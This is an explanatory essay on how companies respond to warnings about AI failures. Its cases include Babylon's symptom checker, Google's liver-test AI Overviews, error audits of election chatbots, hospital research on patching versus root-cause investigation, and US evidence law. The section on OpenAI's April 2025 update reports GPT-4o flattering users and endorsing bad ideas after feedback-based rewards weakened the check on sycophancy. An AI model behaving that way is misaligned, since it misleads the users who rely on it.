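The MHRA had been looking into concerns about Babylon's chatbot since 2018, according to Lintern's *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (2021). When the Financial Times reported on doctors' complaints, Babylon said it had answered the agency's questions and was not under formal investigation, Medical Brief noted. The MHRA met Watkins in October 2020. In a follow-up letter dated 4 December, its clinical director for devices, Duncan McPherson, and its head of software-related device technologies, Johan Ordish, wrote, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share", as HSJ's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’* reports.

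The letter also explained why so little had happened. Several of the issues fell outside the agency's remit, planned new powers over such software were no longer due to come into force, and the agency could not discuss any particular investigation because of confidentiality. Babylon responded that the MHRA had not commented publicly on the safety of its product or penalized the company. It added that it had passed several independent assessments and was applying for certification under European rules, although it no longer had to after Brexit.

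The regulator had now called valid a set of concerns that Watkins first raised more than three years earlier and that Babylon had mostly dismissed as misrepresentations and mistakes. He had needed a public identity, a television programme and a meeting to get this response. Babylon was right that the letter was not a ruling against it, and the letter did not settle whose count of the tests was correct.

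### The model that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI overruled staff who had doubts about an upcoming release and whose job included giving an opinion. They raised these doubts before the release, but the company had to choose between expert judgement and its own figures, just as it would with a warning about a system in use. Much of what is known comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account of its mistake.

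GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, and OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Before release, staff run automated tests and safety checks, and experienced model designers talk to the new version. Finally, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old version.

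The April update did well in the automated tests, and the A/B test suggested users liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them whatever they say, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the users' response and completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new version praised bad ideas and could also encourage anger or impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

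OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In remarks collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback. These explanations are compatible, but outsiders can't check how much each factor contributed.

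The A/B test measured whether people liked the new version, and people tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well on it. The automated tests did not look for sycophancy. OpenAI would probably have seen the same good results whether or not the testers were right, so the results were no reason to overrule them. It could have delayed the update long enough to find out what the testers were noticing and write a test for it. OpenAI now calls its decision to go ahead "the wrong call".

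In OpenAI's favour, "slightly off" gave the company little information to act on. OpenAI has not said how often testers had expressed similar unease about updates that turned out fine. If they had done so every time, ignoring them again would have been an understandable mistake.

The testers may have been more specific than that. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that the team had found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish in validating users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel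 to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. The people deciding on the launch may then have seen a vaguer warning than the one their colleagues had given.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

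Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March update that the company had just restored. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, a less flattering default model. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose laboratory compared the two models, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

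In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had overruled its testers in April partly because it hoped people would use ChatGPT more often, and this was evidently still a strong consideration. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no later launch that OpenAI stopped because of its testers' objections.

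In the weeks after the rollback, OpenAI's support team steered Brooks towards thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback the company had just misread. This advice also looks odd because a thumbs-down records that somebody disliked an answer but not why, and Brooks had already explained his reasons at length.

### Why managers discount bad news

Researchers who study failing software projects use the term "deaf effect" for a decision maker's failure to act on a warning. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey introduced it in 1999, after interviewing auditors who had reported serious trouble in a project. Some of the auditors were ignored by managers, and some lost their jobs. Later researchers ran experiments to find out what makes a manager listen.

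In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who is told that a system has serious problems and must either launch it or delay it for more testing. Cuellar varied how credible the person reporting the problems was and whether reporting them was part of that person's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the warning was, and students who found it relevant were more willing to change course. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014) report the same pattern in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, though the similar design and shared author suggest that the two papers may draw on the same experiment. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) found that the reporter's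 gender also influenced how relevant the warning seemed.

It also matters whether the manager sees the reporter as an ally. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* reports an experiment in which 93 accounting students in Belgium read about an insurance company's new pension system, which could earn €60 million if it reached the market first. In the story, an internal auditor finds serious problems and advises a change of course. Some students read that he was a trusted partner of project teams, and others that he was an opponent with a history of exposing the teams' failings. The story also varied in how strongly top management backed the auditors.

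Among the 78 students with usable answers, those who read about an opponent were more willing to continue the project (regression coefficient for the partner version −0.41, p < 0.001). Including this difference in the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 12% to 28%. Backing from top management made no difference on average. It seemed to make the opponent more persuasive and may have made the partner less so, but this effect was small and needs confirming in a larger group. In two earlier experiments, reported in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) also found that people heed partners more, though the difference shrank when the story described the outcomes as losses instead of gains.

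The experiments have limits. The Belgian students had about three months' work experience on average, and the story told some of them in capital letters that Mr Johnson was "NOT TO BE TRUSTED", so it is unsurprising that those students distrusted him. Nuijten and colleagues did get consistent results from students and practitioners. But all these experiments were about whether to continue a project, not about a fault in an AI system already in use.

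They still fit Watkins's case well. Babylon had not asked him to look for errors, he was anonymous for most of the period, and the company saw him as an enemy. They fit OpenAI's case less well, because its testers had an assigned role and presumably their colleagues' respect, yet OpenAI still favored figures that looked more solid than the testers' feeling.

It can be reasonable to consider a reporter's credibility. When an auditor forecasts that a project will fail, a manager who can't check the forecast has to consider who made it. A warning about a chatbot is often much easier to check. Someone at Babylon could have entered the details of a 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain and read the result within minutes, and Watkins's manners on Twitter would not have affected that result. It therefore makes sense to try to reproduce the failure before judging the person who reported it.

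This does not work when the question is whether an output is harmful, as with Tessa's snack advice. The recipient then has to rely on expertise, and can ask another specialist who has no stake in the dispute, as *Newsnight* did when it asked a cardiologist about the chest-pain result.

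## Testing how far the failure reaches

Once someone has reproduced the failure described in a warning, the next step is to find out how many other inputs cause it. The practitioner who gave the warning has usually seen one or a few wrong answers, while the system may answer a million questions a month.

### Liver blood tests in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are AI-generated summaries that Google places above the ordinary search results. In early 2025 a UK patient charity found that the summary for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" could mislead people with serious liver disease (British Liver Trust, 2026). The summary listed numbers without allowing for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*.

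Vanessa Hebditch, the charity's director of communications and policy, described two more faults. A liver function test, or LFT, is a set of several blood tests, and a reader could easily miss that the figures listed in bold belonged to a different test. The summary also gave no warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Many of them have no symptoms until a late stage, so a reassuring summary might lead them to skip a follow-up appointment.

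The charity treated the summary as one example of a wider problem. It worked with other health organizations, including the Patient Information Forum (PIF), a membership body for producers of health information. In May 2025 they completed a report on Google's AI search results, with contributions from 70 organizations. They did not publish it until January 2026, and it is unclear when Google first saw it.

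That month the Guardian published an investigation of health-related AI Overviews. Google then removed the summaries for the liver blood test question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". The Guardian reported the removals on Sunday 11 January, and on the Tuesday neither search produced a summary, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). But the Guardian had found that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced summaries. A patient with a printed result might well type either phrase. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) noted that Google had removed summaries only for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole.

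Google said it was reviewing the new examples, and later checks reportedly found no summary for those two phrases either. Google may have blocked two more phrases or made a wider change. It doesn't comment on individual removals, so outsiders could only have tested which it was by trying wordings that no newspaper had printed.

Google disputed that the summaries were generally wrong. A spokesperson told The Independent that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. This may well be true, since laboratories use different reference ranges and each number could have come from a sound source. But Hebditch objected mainly to what the summary left out, and a list of correct numbers can still mislead a patient whose laboratory uses different ranges. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026),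 an audit of the feature, treats the quality of the sources and the fidelity of the claims as separate questions, but a summary could do well on both and still omit the warning that matters most to a patient.

*AI-generated health summaries removed*, an article by the diabetes charity DRWF, reports that Hebditch welcomed the removals but worried that the whole exercise was "nit-picking a single search result". She said Google could switch off one summary without tackling the bigger issue of AI Overviews for health. The article adds that summaries about cancer and mental health that experts had called "completely wrong" or "really dangerous" were still available. Still, the single result was useful to the campaign, because Google acted within two weeks once a newspaper had printed an exact query, whereas the problem had persisted for months after 70 organizations contributed to a general report.

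Google does not seem to have published what it has changed since. In February 2026 it still did not show health disclaimers when users first saw medical advice, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. The disclaimers came below the summary in smaller, lighter type, which Google did not deny. In November the charity, now called Liver UK, signed an open letter asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information. Liver UK (2026) complains that AI answers don't always prioritize trusted sources or show where their information came from. That complaint covers AI tools in general, so it is only weak evidence about AI Overviews today.

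### Varying the question

Google's staff could have found the "lft" searches themselves by testing variations of the reported question. Such testing starts with asking the exact question several times, each in a fresh session. If a system gets a question wrong 30% of the time, a single retry will look fine 70% of the time, but ten retries in a row will all look fine only about 3% of the time. The tester should use the same website or app as the public, because a developer's version may have different standing instructions or lack access to the same documents.

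The tester then rewords the question without changing its meaning. Patients abbreviate, misspell, write in other languages and paste in their own results. Helpline records and a search engine's autocomplete suggestions are better sources of wordings than the tester's imagination. The correct advice should not change, so a change in the substance of the answer suggests a problem.

Next the tester changes the patient or the context. The question might come from a pregnant woman, a 70-year-old man or someone already diagnosed with liver disease. The right answer may be different for these patients, so an unchanged answer from the system can be a failure. Someone with medical knowledge has to write the correct answers beforehand, and the practitioner who sent the warning may be willing to help.

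The tester then tries nearby topics, chosen according to what seems to be wrong. Each criticism of the liver summary suggests a different topic. If the summary ignores age and sex, the software should also fail on other results that depend on them, such as haemoglobin. If the software muddles tests that laboratories report as a set, the tester should try a full blood count. If it treats a normal result as proof of good health, it may also mislead men about the PSA blood test, since a man with prostate cancer can have a normal PSA. A tester who tried only haemoglobin could miss the other two problems.

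The team also has to decide what counts as a failure before reading any answers. As the dispute over the liver summaries showed, an answer can contain no false statements and still lead a patient to a dangerous conclusion. Recording a verdict on each count takes little extra work and makes it harder to choose the more convenient one later.

### What 60 good answers can rule out

A second failure with the same cause is enough to show that the problem extends beyond the reported instance, but showing that a problem is rare takes much more testing.

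Suppose a team tries 60 rewordings and gets 60 good answers. Let *p* be the share of such questions that the system gets wrong. The chance of 60 good answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. If *p* were 10%, this chance would be about 0.2%, so the team can be fairly sure that the failure rate is below 10%. If *p* were 1%, the chance would be 55%, so 60 good answers would be no surprise.

By convention, statisticians draw the line at the failure rate for which such a clean result would have a 5% chance. They call this rate the 95% upper bound. For *n* tests without a failure, it is the solution of

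(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. For 60 tests it gives 3/60, or 5%, and the exact figure is 4.9%.

If people ask a million such questions, a failure rate of 5% means 50,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and the 60 tests can't tell these possibilities apart. A larger test lowers the bound, but slowly:

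| Tests, all with good answers | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Whether a bound is good enough depends on the harm the failure could cause. A shop might accept a 1% chance that its chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, but a pharmacy could hardly accept a 1% chance that its chatbot gives an adult dose for a child.

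The shortcut works only when there are no failures. With one failure in 60, the best estimate of the rate is 1.7% and the upper bound is just under 8%. With six, the estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 20%.

The calculation also assumes that every test is a separate random draw from the questions people ask. Trying 20 wordings three times each does not give 60 independent tests. The repeats help to show how much the answers to those 20 wordings vary, but not how the system would answer a different wording.

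### Whose questions are in the test

The bound means little if the test questions differ from the ones people ask. Suppose the web team for the invented pharmacy chatbot, which gives adult doses for children, has added its keyword rule for messages that contain "paracetamol" and "year-old". The team then tests 60 rewordings that all contain both terms, and every answer is safe. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, but only for messages that contain both terms. If 40% of parents write "toddler" or "my son is four" instead, and the chatbot still gives all of them the adult dose, the true failure rate is at least 40%.

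People who know about a patch can easily make this mistake because they have the reported wording in mind when they invent new ones. It is better for someone who hasn't seen the patch to collect the wordings, preferably from real messages.

A practitioner's test cases are unrepresentative in the opposite way. Experts pick the cases most likely to go wrong, which is a very good way to find faults. If a fault affects one question in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of triggering it, whereas a specialist who suspects the fault may find it on the first try. But the share of hand-picked cases that fail depends on who picked them, so neither side's figures in the Babylon dispute measured how often the chatbot failed real patients. If an expert's 60 hardest cases all pass, the failure rate on ordinary questions is probably lower than on cases like those. That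 conclusion depends on trusting the expert, though, and the rule of three can't quantify it.

Estimating how often the failure occurs in actual use requires a random sample of real queries. Usually only the operator or the developer has records of these queries. Because people's health questions are sensitive, the operator may need to remove names and limit who reads the records.

Even a large sample may contain few relevant cases. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week. About 0.51% of the US conversations were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002% were requests that broke the company's election rules. If the whole sample was American, that would be about 1,275 conversations about elections or voting and five requests that broke the rules. With only five cases, the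 true rate of such requests could plausibly be anything from a third of the estimate to more than double it.

Sampling within the topic therefore works better when the topic is rare. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gets a million messages a month, of which 2,000 are about children's doses. A random sample of 300 messages would include, on average, less than one about a child's dose. If all 300 answers were good, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%, or 10,000 messages a month, so the chatbot could still be getting every child's dose wrong. If the team instead drew its 300 messages from the 2,000 about children's doses, the same 1% bound would allow about 20 wrong answers.

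The team first has to find those 2,000 messages. A search for "paracetamol" would miss brand names, misspellings and parents who ask only about "the pink medicine". Reading a few hundred of the messages the search left out would give some idea of how many relevant ones it missed.

An estimate also goes out of date as people's questions change. On Election Day in November 2026, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). This was about ten times the share in the earlier sample. If the error rate on such questions had stayed the same, wrong answers to them would also have been about ten times as common among all conversations.

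### A warning about one answer in three

In a PIF survey cited by the British Liver Trust, 49% of members had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in AI Overviews. This is reasonable evidence that the problem affected many health topics, but it does not measure how often the summaries were wrong, because a member who found one error in 100 summaries counted the same as a member who found 100 errors.

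An American nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, measured error rates before the 2026 midterm elections. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports tests that the firm Dewey Digital ran on seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers to questions about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races. They used common searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word.

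In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In a separate count, 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either such an error or a misleading claim. These figures show how the result depends on the definition of failure, which readers could not see from Google's statement about "many instances."

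Error rates varied widely between services. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each service supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. So a voter's risk of getting a bad answer depended heavily on which service they used, and a company with a low rate could have pointed out that the overall figure overstated its own.

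The researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish for Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Testing only in English would have missed this gap.

Autocomplete phrases are closer to real use than cases chosen by an expert, but they come from a search engine. People may write longer messages to a chatbot, mention their own circumstances and ask follow-up questions. Autocomplete also does not show how many people typed each phrase, and the candidate questions covered only close races. The 13.9% is therefore an error rate for this set of questions. The share of actual voters who got a wrong answer could be higher or lower, and the companies could measure it from their own records.

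A company can't respond to an error rate the way Google responded to the liver searches, because there is no single output to remove. To lower a rate of one in three, it has to change something that affects many answers. It can also dispute the method, and if the method is published, it has something specific to dispute. But a rate alone gives engineers little help in finding the cause, so a good warning of this kind also includes the individual wrong answers.

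The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in mid-October, before Gardner published these results, that Claude would use official voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. This change could plausibly reduce outdated answers to a whole class of questions. Some or all of the October answers may date from before the change, so the rate of one in three may not describe Claude on Election Day.

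In December Anthropic wrote that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. This helps voters who follow the link, but those who rely on Claude's own answer still need it to be correct. Asking Claude the same voting questions again after the change, and judging the answers by the same rules, would show whether it had become more accurate.

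## Deciding whether to investigate

Once a team has reproduced a failure and has some idea of how widespread it is, the next step is to decide whether to look for the cause. Teams often skip this decision because removing the bad output has already ended the complaint. The most detailed research on why people stop at that point comes from hospitals and factories, so applying it to AI companies relies partly on analogy.

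### Why capable nurses patched

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals and counted 194 failures. They classed 166 as problems, in which something such as a missing medicine or a broken machine got in the way of a nurse's task. The other 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for a procedure she did not need.

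One night a nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and the people responsible for the supply didn't hear about the problem. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. In second-order problem solving, the worker also addresses the cause. They counted even telling a manager or the responsible department as second-order, but only 7% of the nurses' responses qualified.

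These nurses were competent and hardworking. The researchers had picked eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. Nine of the ten nurses they watched for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for 45 minutes on average. The problems they faced were simple. A typical one was an ordinary food tray arriving for a diabetic patient.

Tucker and Edmondson blame nurses' habit of taking personal responsibility for whatever comes up, staffing that leaves no time to spare, and managers who leave nurses to run things themselves, all of which hospitals tend to regard as strengths. Of the nurses interviewed, 70% thought their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone. Documenting a problem could take seven minutes, compared with two for a nurse's average task, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem*.

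A support engineer who deletes a bad chatbot answer is in much the same position. The user has been helped, the ticket is closed and the next one is waiting. But the nurses were mostly clearing obstacles to their own work, whereas the engineer is handling a failure that may have hurt a stranger. The observers could also have missed a nurse who raised a problem at a meeting the following week.

Hospitals often record harm to a patient without investigating it. The inspector general of the US health department examined how hospitals responded when patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, were harmed. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* gives the main findings, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures. The hospitals' systems had recorded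 94 of the 266 harm events in the sample. Of the 48 recorded events that the inspectors had enough information about, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

Eleven improvements from 17 investigations is a good result, but investigating the other 31 events might not have led to as many. An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals investigated the events they thought most likely to lead to improvements. Hospitals that decided against investigating said the harm was not preventable, was a known risk of the treatment, or had a cause they had identified and dealt with at once. Some of them were surely right, but one purpose of an investigation is to find out whether the harm was preventable.

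Training may help. Bijl, Ahaus and colleagues (2019), in *Role of lean leadership in the lean maturity—second-order problem-solving relationship*, interviewed 42 staff from 14 nursing teams in a Dutch hospital that was introducing an improvement programme. Members of teams that had progressed further with the programme's methods went beyond workarounds more often, and a team's progress accounted for 46% of the variation in problem-solving scores. However, the scores for progress and problem-solving came from the same interviews, in which nurses described what they would do in invented situations, so an enthusiastic team could have scored well on both without behaving differently on the ward.

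### How quick fixes use up the time for prevention

The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study spent an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift working around failures. That time could have gone into preventing some of the failures. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors to explain how organizations get stuck working around failures instead of preventing them.

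Output depends on how long people work and on how good the process is, which Repenning and Sterman call its capability. A manager who is behind target can either improve the process or get people to work more. Improvement takes months and may fail. Cutting maintenance and training frees time today, and the process does not get worse immediately, so the cut seems to have worked. Later, breakdowns increase, and repairing them leaves even less time for prevention. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

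Suppose a chatbot team has 40 hours a week for complaints and each patch takes two hours. With ten complaints a week, the team spends 20 hours on patches and has 20 left to look for causes. If users and complaints both double, patches take all 40 hours, and the causes the team no longer has time to find will keep producing complaints.

Preventing problems instead of repeatedly fixing them costs more at first. At a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a prevention programme. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the plant burning off waste butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had known about this solution for eight years but believed there was no time or money for such work.

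Rewards also favor patching over investigating. The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company, and a project leader elsewhere said he had got his job by rescuing troubled projects. An engineer who removes an embarrassing chatbot answer within the hour has much more to show for it than a colleague who spends three weeks preventing answers that nobody will ever see.

Repenning and Sterman's evidence shows that the trap exists, but not how common it is. Their best comparison is from the chemical company Du Pont, where maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted a prevention programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. The plants weren't assigned at random, so the ones that joined may have had better managers. Software also doesn't wear out as pumps do, but it still needs maintenance because the things around it change, as when a pharmacy redesigns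 its leaflets, and because someone has to keep a growing set of keyword rules from interfering with one another.

### Two organizations and one fault

About 91% of the problems Tucker and Edmondson recorded involved a breakdown in getting information or materials to the nurse, so the cause often lay in another department. When nurses needed help, they mostly asked someone they were close to. They went to the source of the problem in only 12 cases.

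Much the same can happen between an AI system's operator and its developer. Suppose the hypothetical pharmacy chain, whose chatbot gives adult doses for children, bought the chatbot from a supplier. The chain can add a keyword rule itself, but it can't see how the supplier's software splits up the leaflets. The supplier can, but it may never hear about the complaint once the rule has dealt with it.

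If 20 chains use the same software and each gets one such complaint a year, each sees an isolated oddity. The supplier would see 20 complaints with a common pattern if the chains passed them on. Each chain also has less reason to pay for an investigation, because it would get only a small part of the benefit.

Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, is the clearest documented example of checks that neither the operator nor the developer took responsibility for. A contract can prevent this by naming who investigates and giving the operator the right to ask where an output came from.

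### Release dates and headlines

An investigation needs the same engineers as the next release, and it may turn up a reason to delay that release. Repenning and Sterman found that engineers in every organization they studied kept serious design problems from their managers because they feared the consequences. At one company, their motto was that you never reveal a problem until you also have the solution. People who follow that motto will report a bad output once they have patched it, but not while it is still unexplained.

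AI companies face similar pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, despite its testers' doubts, partly because it hoped people would use ChatGPT more. That decision was about a launch, but a company that won't delay a launch to investigate its own staff's doubts seems unlikely to investigate a warning emailed by an outsider.

A patch also helps a company manage publicity. A journalist who repeats the search finds the bad answer gone and can report that the company has acted. An investigation keeps the story in the news and may uncover worse problems. Google removed the liver-test summaries that the Guardian had named, as a company responding to publicity would be expected to do, though this motive is a guess.

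Patching becomes less attractive if the failure comes back, because the company then has to explain why it fixed only the example reported in the newspaper. OpenAI published a frank account of its April mistake, which shows that a large company can at least choose to explain itself in public.

### What US evidence law protects

Lawyers have a more specific reason to prefer patches. US federal courts treat a repair and an investigation differently when someone sues.

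If a defendant takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the plaintiff from using that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, a company might hesitate to repair a dangerous product for fear that a court would treat the repair as an admission of fault. The court may still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

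The rule does not generally cover an investigation into the cause. *Rigsbee v. City & County of Honolulu*, a 2019 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, concerned a firefighter who died after an accident in ocean rescue training. The city wanted to keep the fire department's investigation report out of the trial. The judge excluded the four pages of recommendations but admitted the rest, including the findings and contributing factors, because an internal investigation is not itself a remedial measure.

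If a parent sued the pharmacy chain in a US federal court over an overdose, the jury might therefore read the engineer's memo about the cut tables but hear nothing about the keyword rule the chain added afterwards. The law varies from court to court. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts notes that its courts have extended the protection to the results of a defendant's investigation. Federal judges in Louisiana have disagreed about whether it covers reports that recommend repairs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation* (2017).

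Rule 407 also does not protect patches made before the event that injured the plaintiff, according to a 1997 committee note reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). Suppose a practitioner sends a warning in October, the operator patches the output, and the same fault injures a user in May. Rule 407 would not keep the October patch out of that user's lawsuit, and the user could cite it as evidence that the operator knew of the danger. So an operator that patches without investigating may leave the fault unrepaired and create a record that it knew about the danger.

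Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission an investigation, hoping to keep the results confidential. This failed for the bank Capital One after a 2019 data breach. The court asked whether the security firm Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report without the prospect of a lawsuit, according to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*. It ordered the bank to hand over the report, largely because the bank had already engaged Mandiant for such work before the breach. JD Supra's *Capital One Court Sends Mixed Signals* points out that the ruling creates an awkward incentive for companies that want to plan their investigations in advance. Other courts have been more flexible. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* cites decisions that protect an investigation if preparing for litigation was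 one of the main reasons for it.

There is direct evidence that lawyers interfered with research at Meta. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court examined four internal documents about research on teenagers in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* She wrote that Meta's lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability. Williams ordered Meta to produce the documents under an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause that the exception applied and did not find that Meta had committed misconduct.

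Meta described the exchanges as routine and appropriate (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). In January 2026, a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta research documents (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's order, finding no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Case Updates*). Although the case concerns research on a social network, a chatbot developer's lawyers could worry about a root-cause report for the same reason.

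Their worry is realistic. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users, and a day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* reports that the New Mexico trial examined a large amount of Meta's internal correspondence and reports on child safety. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* describes lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and the companion-chatbot company Character.AI over harm to chatbot users.

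But the verdicts do not show that ignorance is safer. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, thought the internal findings seemed to contradict Meta's public portrayal of itself. A company that acts on its findings and describes them accurately does not have that problem. Amy Mushahwar, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the one that worries researchers. She says that platforms, including generative AI ones, need engineering systems and metrics to prove that they follow their safety policies.

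The practitioner still has a copy of the warning, so declining to investigate does not remove the evidence. Lawyers can reasonably advise on how to write up an investigation, but an organization that avoids one is gambling that the failure won't recur.

### The case for patching

A patch takes minutes and protects the next person who types the same thing. If an AI system gives the wrong dose for a child, other parents will keep asking about doses while engineers search for the cause. Many warnings also turn out to be mistaken. Babylon Health accepted only 20 of nearly 100 concerns about its symptom checker, and even if it rejected too many, some of those were probably wrong. An organization with thousands of reports and three engineers can't investigate them all, and a week of investigating a harmless oddity delays work on dangerous problems.

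The case for patching is stronger for neural networks, the technology behind large language models. They compute each answer from billions of numbers set during training, so there may be no faulty line of code to find. A team could search for months and end up with only a guess. Even if it found the cause, fixing it might require retraining the model, which is expensive and can create new faults, and the developer may replace the model within the year anyway. Repenning and Sterman, who strongly favor prevention, concede that improvement efforts don't always find the root cause. When a failure of this kind is rare and mild, a patch is a sensible use of limited time.

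Urgency is a reason to patch a problem first, but not to skip the follow-up. One nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study received a sleeping child whose specialized bed should have stayed in intensive care. She had the bed returned and called the intensive-care manager to explain what had happened, so that it would not happen again. The call did not delay the patient's care.

Mistaken reports are a reason to reproduce the failure first, and only confirmed failures need go further.

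The shortage of staff is a harder objection to rebut. It is a good reason to skip a particular report but not to skip every report, because causes that nobody fixes keep producing new ones. This argument applies only to failures that recur, and some errors may never come back.

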